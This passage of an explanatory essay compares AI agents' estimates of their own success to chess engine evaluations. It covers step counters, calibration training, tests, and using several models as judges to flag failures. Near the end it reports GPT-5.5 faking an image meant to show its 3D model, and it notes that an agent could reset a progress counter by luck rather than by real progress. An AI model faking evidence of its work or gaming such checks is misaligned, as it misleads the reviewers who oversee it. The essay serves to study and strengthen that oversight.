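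Some indirect evidence suggests that counting steps can work. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to estimate its chance of success at each step of household tasks, text games and simulated online shopping. A simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 in the three settings, against 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 for the trained estimates. The step count probably predicts failure because failing runs last longer, in which case it is of little use at the start of a run. It also includes steps that made progress, so these results don't test a clock that resets after progress, which remains an analogy.

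An agent can also reset the counter without making progress, as Rybka did with its pawn moves. In Epoch's experiment, a lucky rerun could produce a new best score even though the method was no better. A counter that accepted any new best score as a verified change would then have gone back to zero. The counter should reset only for a result that noise is unlikely to produce, such as an improvement that holds up in a second run.

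### Corrections learned from outcomes

Correction history adjusts Stockfish's evaluation using the results of its own search, so it cannot detect an error that the evaluation and the search share. An agent's estimates of its progress can be compared with actual outcomes if someone records whether its earlier tasks succeeded.

The simplest method is to rescale the estimates. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, like the one in Stockfish's win-probability formula, to past estimates and results. Applied to GPT's estimates for finished patches, it gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But assigning 35 percent to every GPT patch would give no calibration error on these tasks, and it would not show a reviewer which patches to check. Rescaling also keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

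Hathidara used the outcomes to train the model itself. If c is the estimate and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the central part of the reward is

$$1-(c-Y)^2.$$

When the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when the estimate c equals p. For a task with a 30 percent chance of success, the average reward is 0.43 for an estimate of 90 percent and 0.79 for an estimate of 30 percent. Every step of the run gets the final result as its label. Hathidara chose this target because several actions can be reasonable at a given step, which makes it hard to define whether a single step is correct.

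Training on recorded runs raised the AUROC from near chance to the figures given above, and the 10% of steps with the highest estimates came from successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step. After controlling for step number and output length, the AUROC was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with roughly 0.5 for the untrained model. Training the model while it acted in the household environment cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate.

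Most of the improvement was in identifying difficult tasks. From the first step, the trained model's estimates showed which tasks it was likely to fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. The estimates are therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to give to a person than for deciding when to abandon a run. The experiments used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may learn more from the same training.

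Corrections like these raise false alarms when the tasks change. Suppose a developer fits the correction to GPT's results on SWE-bench Pro and then uses the agent for simple repairs, where it succeeds 80 percent of the time. The corrected estimates would stay near 35 percent, so most of the patches the developer sent for review would be good. The same problem arises with a new model until the developer has enough of its results. Corrections can also miss failures, because one that is right on average can still badly overestimate the chance of success on a rare kind of task, as Stockfish's win probabilities do with fortresses.

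### Tests and proofs

A tablebase replaces an engine's estimate with a known result, and a test can do the same for an agent's estimate. Kaddour and colleagues did not let their estimating agents run code, so their results show how unreliable estimates based on reading alone are. A programmer would usually run some code before giving an estimate.

In one of their examples, a patch for the website Open Library was supposed to make a new identifier available. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of working because it followed the pattern of similar code. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25 percent, having noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the output. The patch failed. One test that requested a record and looked for the identifier would have settled the question without an estimate.

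Similar checks would have caught both of Epoch's examples. A program could have counted the empty answers in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment and stopped it before the analysis. For the training methods, Epoch could fix the number of runs in advance, or rerun the chosen version and use the new score instead, since choosing the best of ten runs inflates only the original one.

Some infeasible tasks also allow an exact check. If a task needs a payment tool and the list of tools does not include one, a program can detect this without using a language model. But someone first has to know which tools are essential. Cheng and colleagues could identify them only from tasks that other models had already solved, and an agent facing a new kind of task has no solved examples to use.

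Good work can also fail a test, perhaps because the test machine is missing a program or because the test accepts only one of several valid solutions. Before treating a failure as evidence against the agent, a developer can run the same test on a solution known to be correct.

### Judges with different training

Comparing the judgments of several models could reveal a false estimate if the models make different errors, but some errors are shared. In Go, the adversary trained against KataGo also occasionally beat other programs. The coding study found shared errors in language models too. Before the attempts, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of those agreements were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, the same models agreed in 44 percent of cases and were right in 38 percent of those. Agreement between overly optimistic models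 is therefore poor evidence of success, though the bug-finding prompt made the comparison somewhat more useful.

Disagreement can be misleading as well, because some judges give higher numbers to everything. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks:

| Judge | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
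| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

Gemini's estimates were 17 points higher than GPT's for one set of patches and 21 points higher for the other. A rule that flagged every 15-point disagreement between the two judges would catch a great many patches, mostly because of this constant difference. Subtracting each judge's average from its estimates first would remove the difference.

GPT gave higher estimates for its own patches, which the study attributes to self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than its own, and GPT had succeeded more often on the full set of tasks. Both models may have rated GPT's patches higher because those patches were better, or looked better.

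Adding more judges does not necessarily help either, because many weak judges can make a combined estimate worse than that of a few good ones. In Wilson's comparison, a team of the ten best bots was almost level with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind. A developer therefore needs past results to decide which judges to include.

The judges also need access to the right evidence. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a test of AI agents on freelance projects in which a second agent reviewed the work as critically as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The agents still failed to reach professional quality on most projects. On one project, GPT-5.5 faked the image meant to show its 3D model. To detect this, a judge has to open the model and inspect its geometry. Two judges that look only at the image could both accept it, no matter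 how different their training was.
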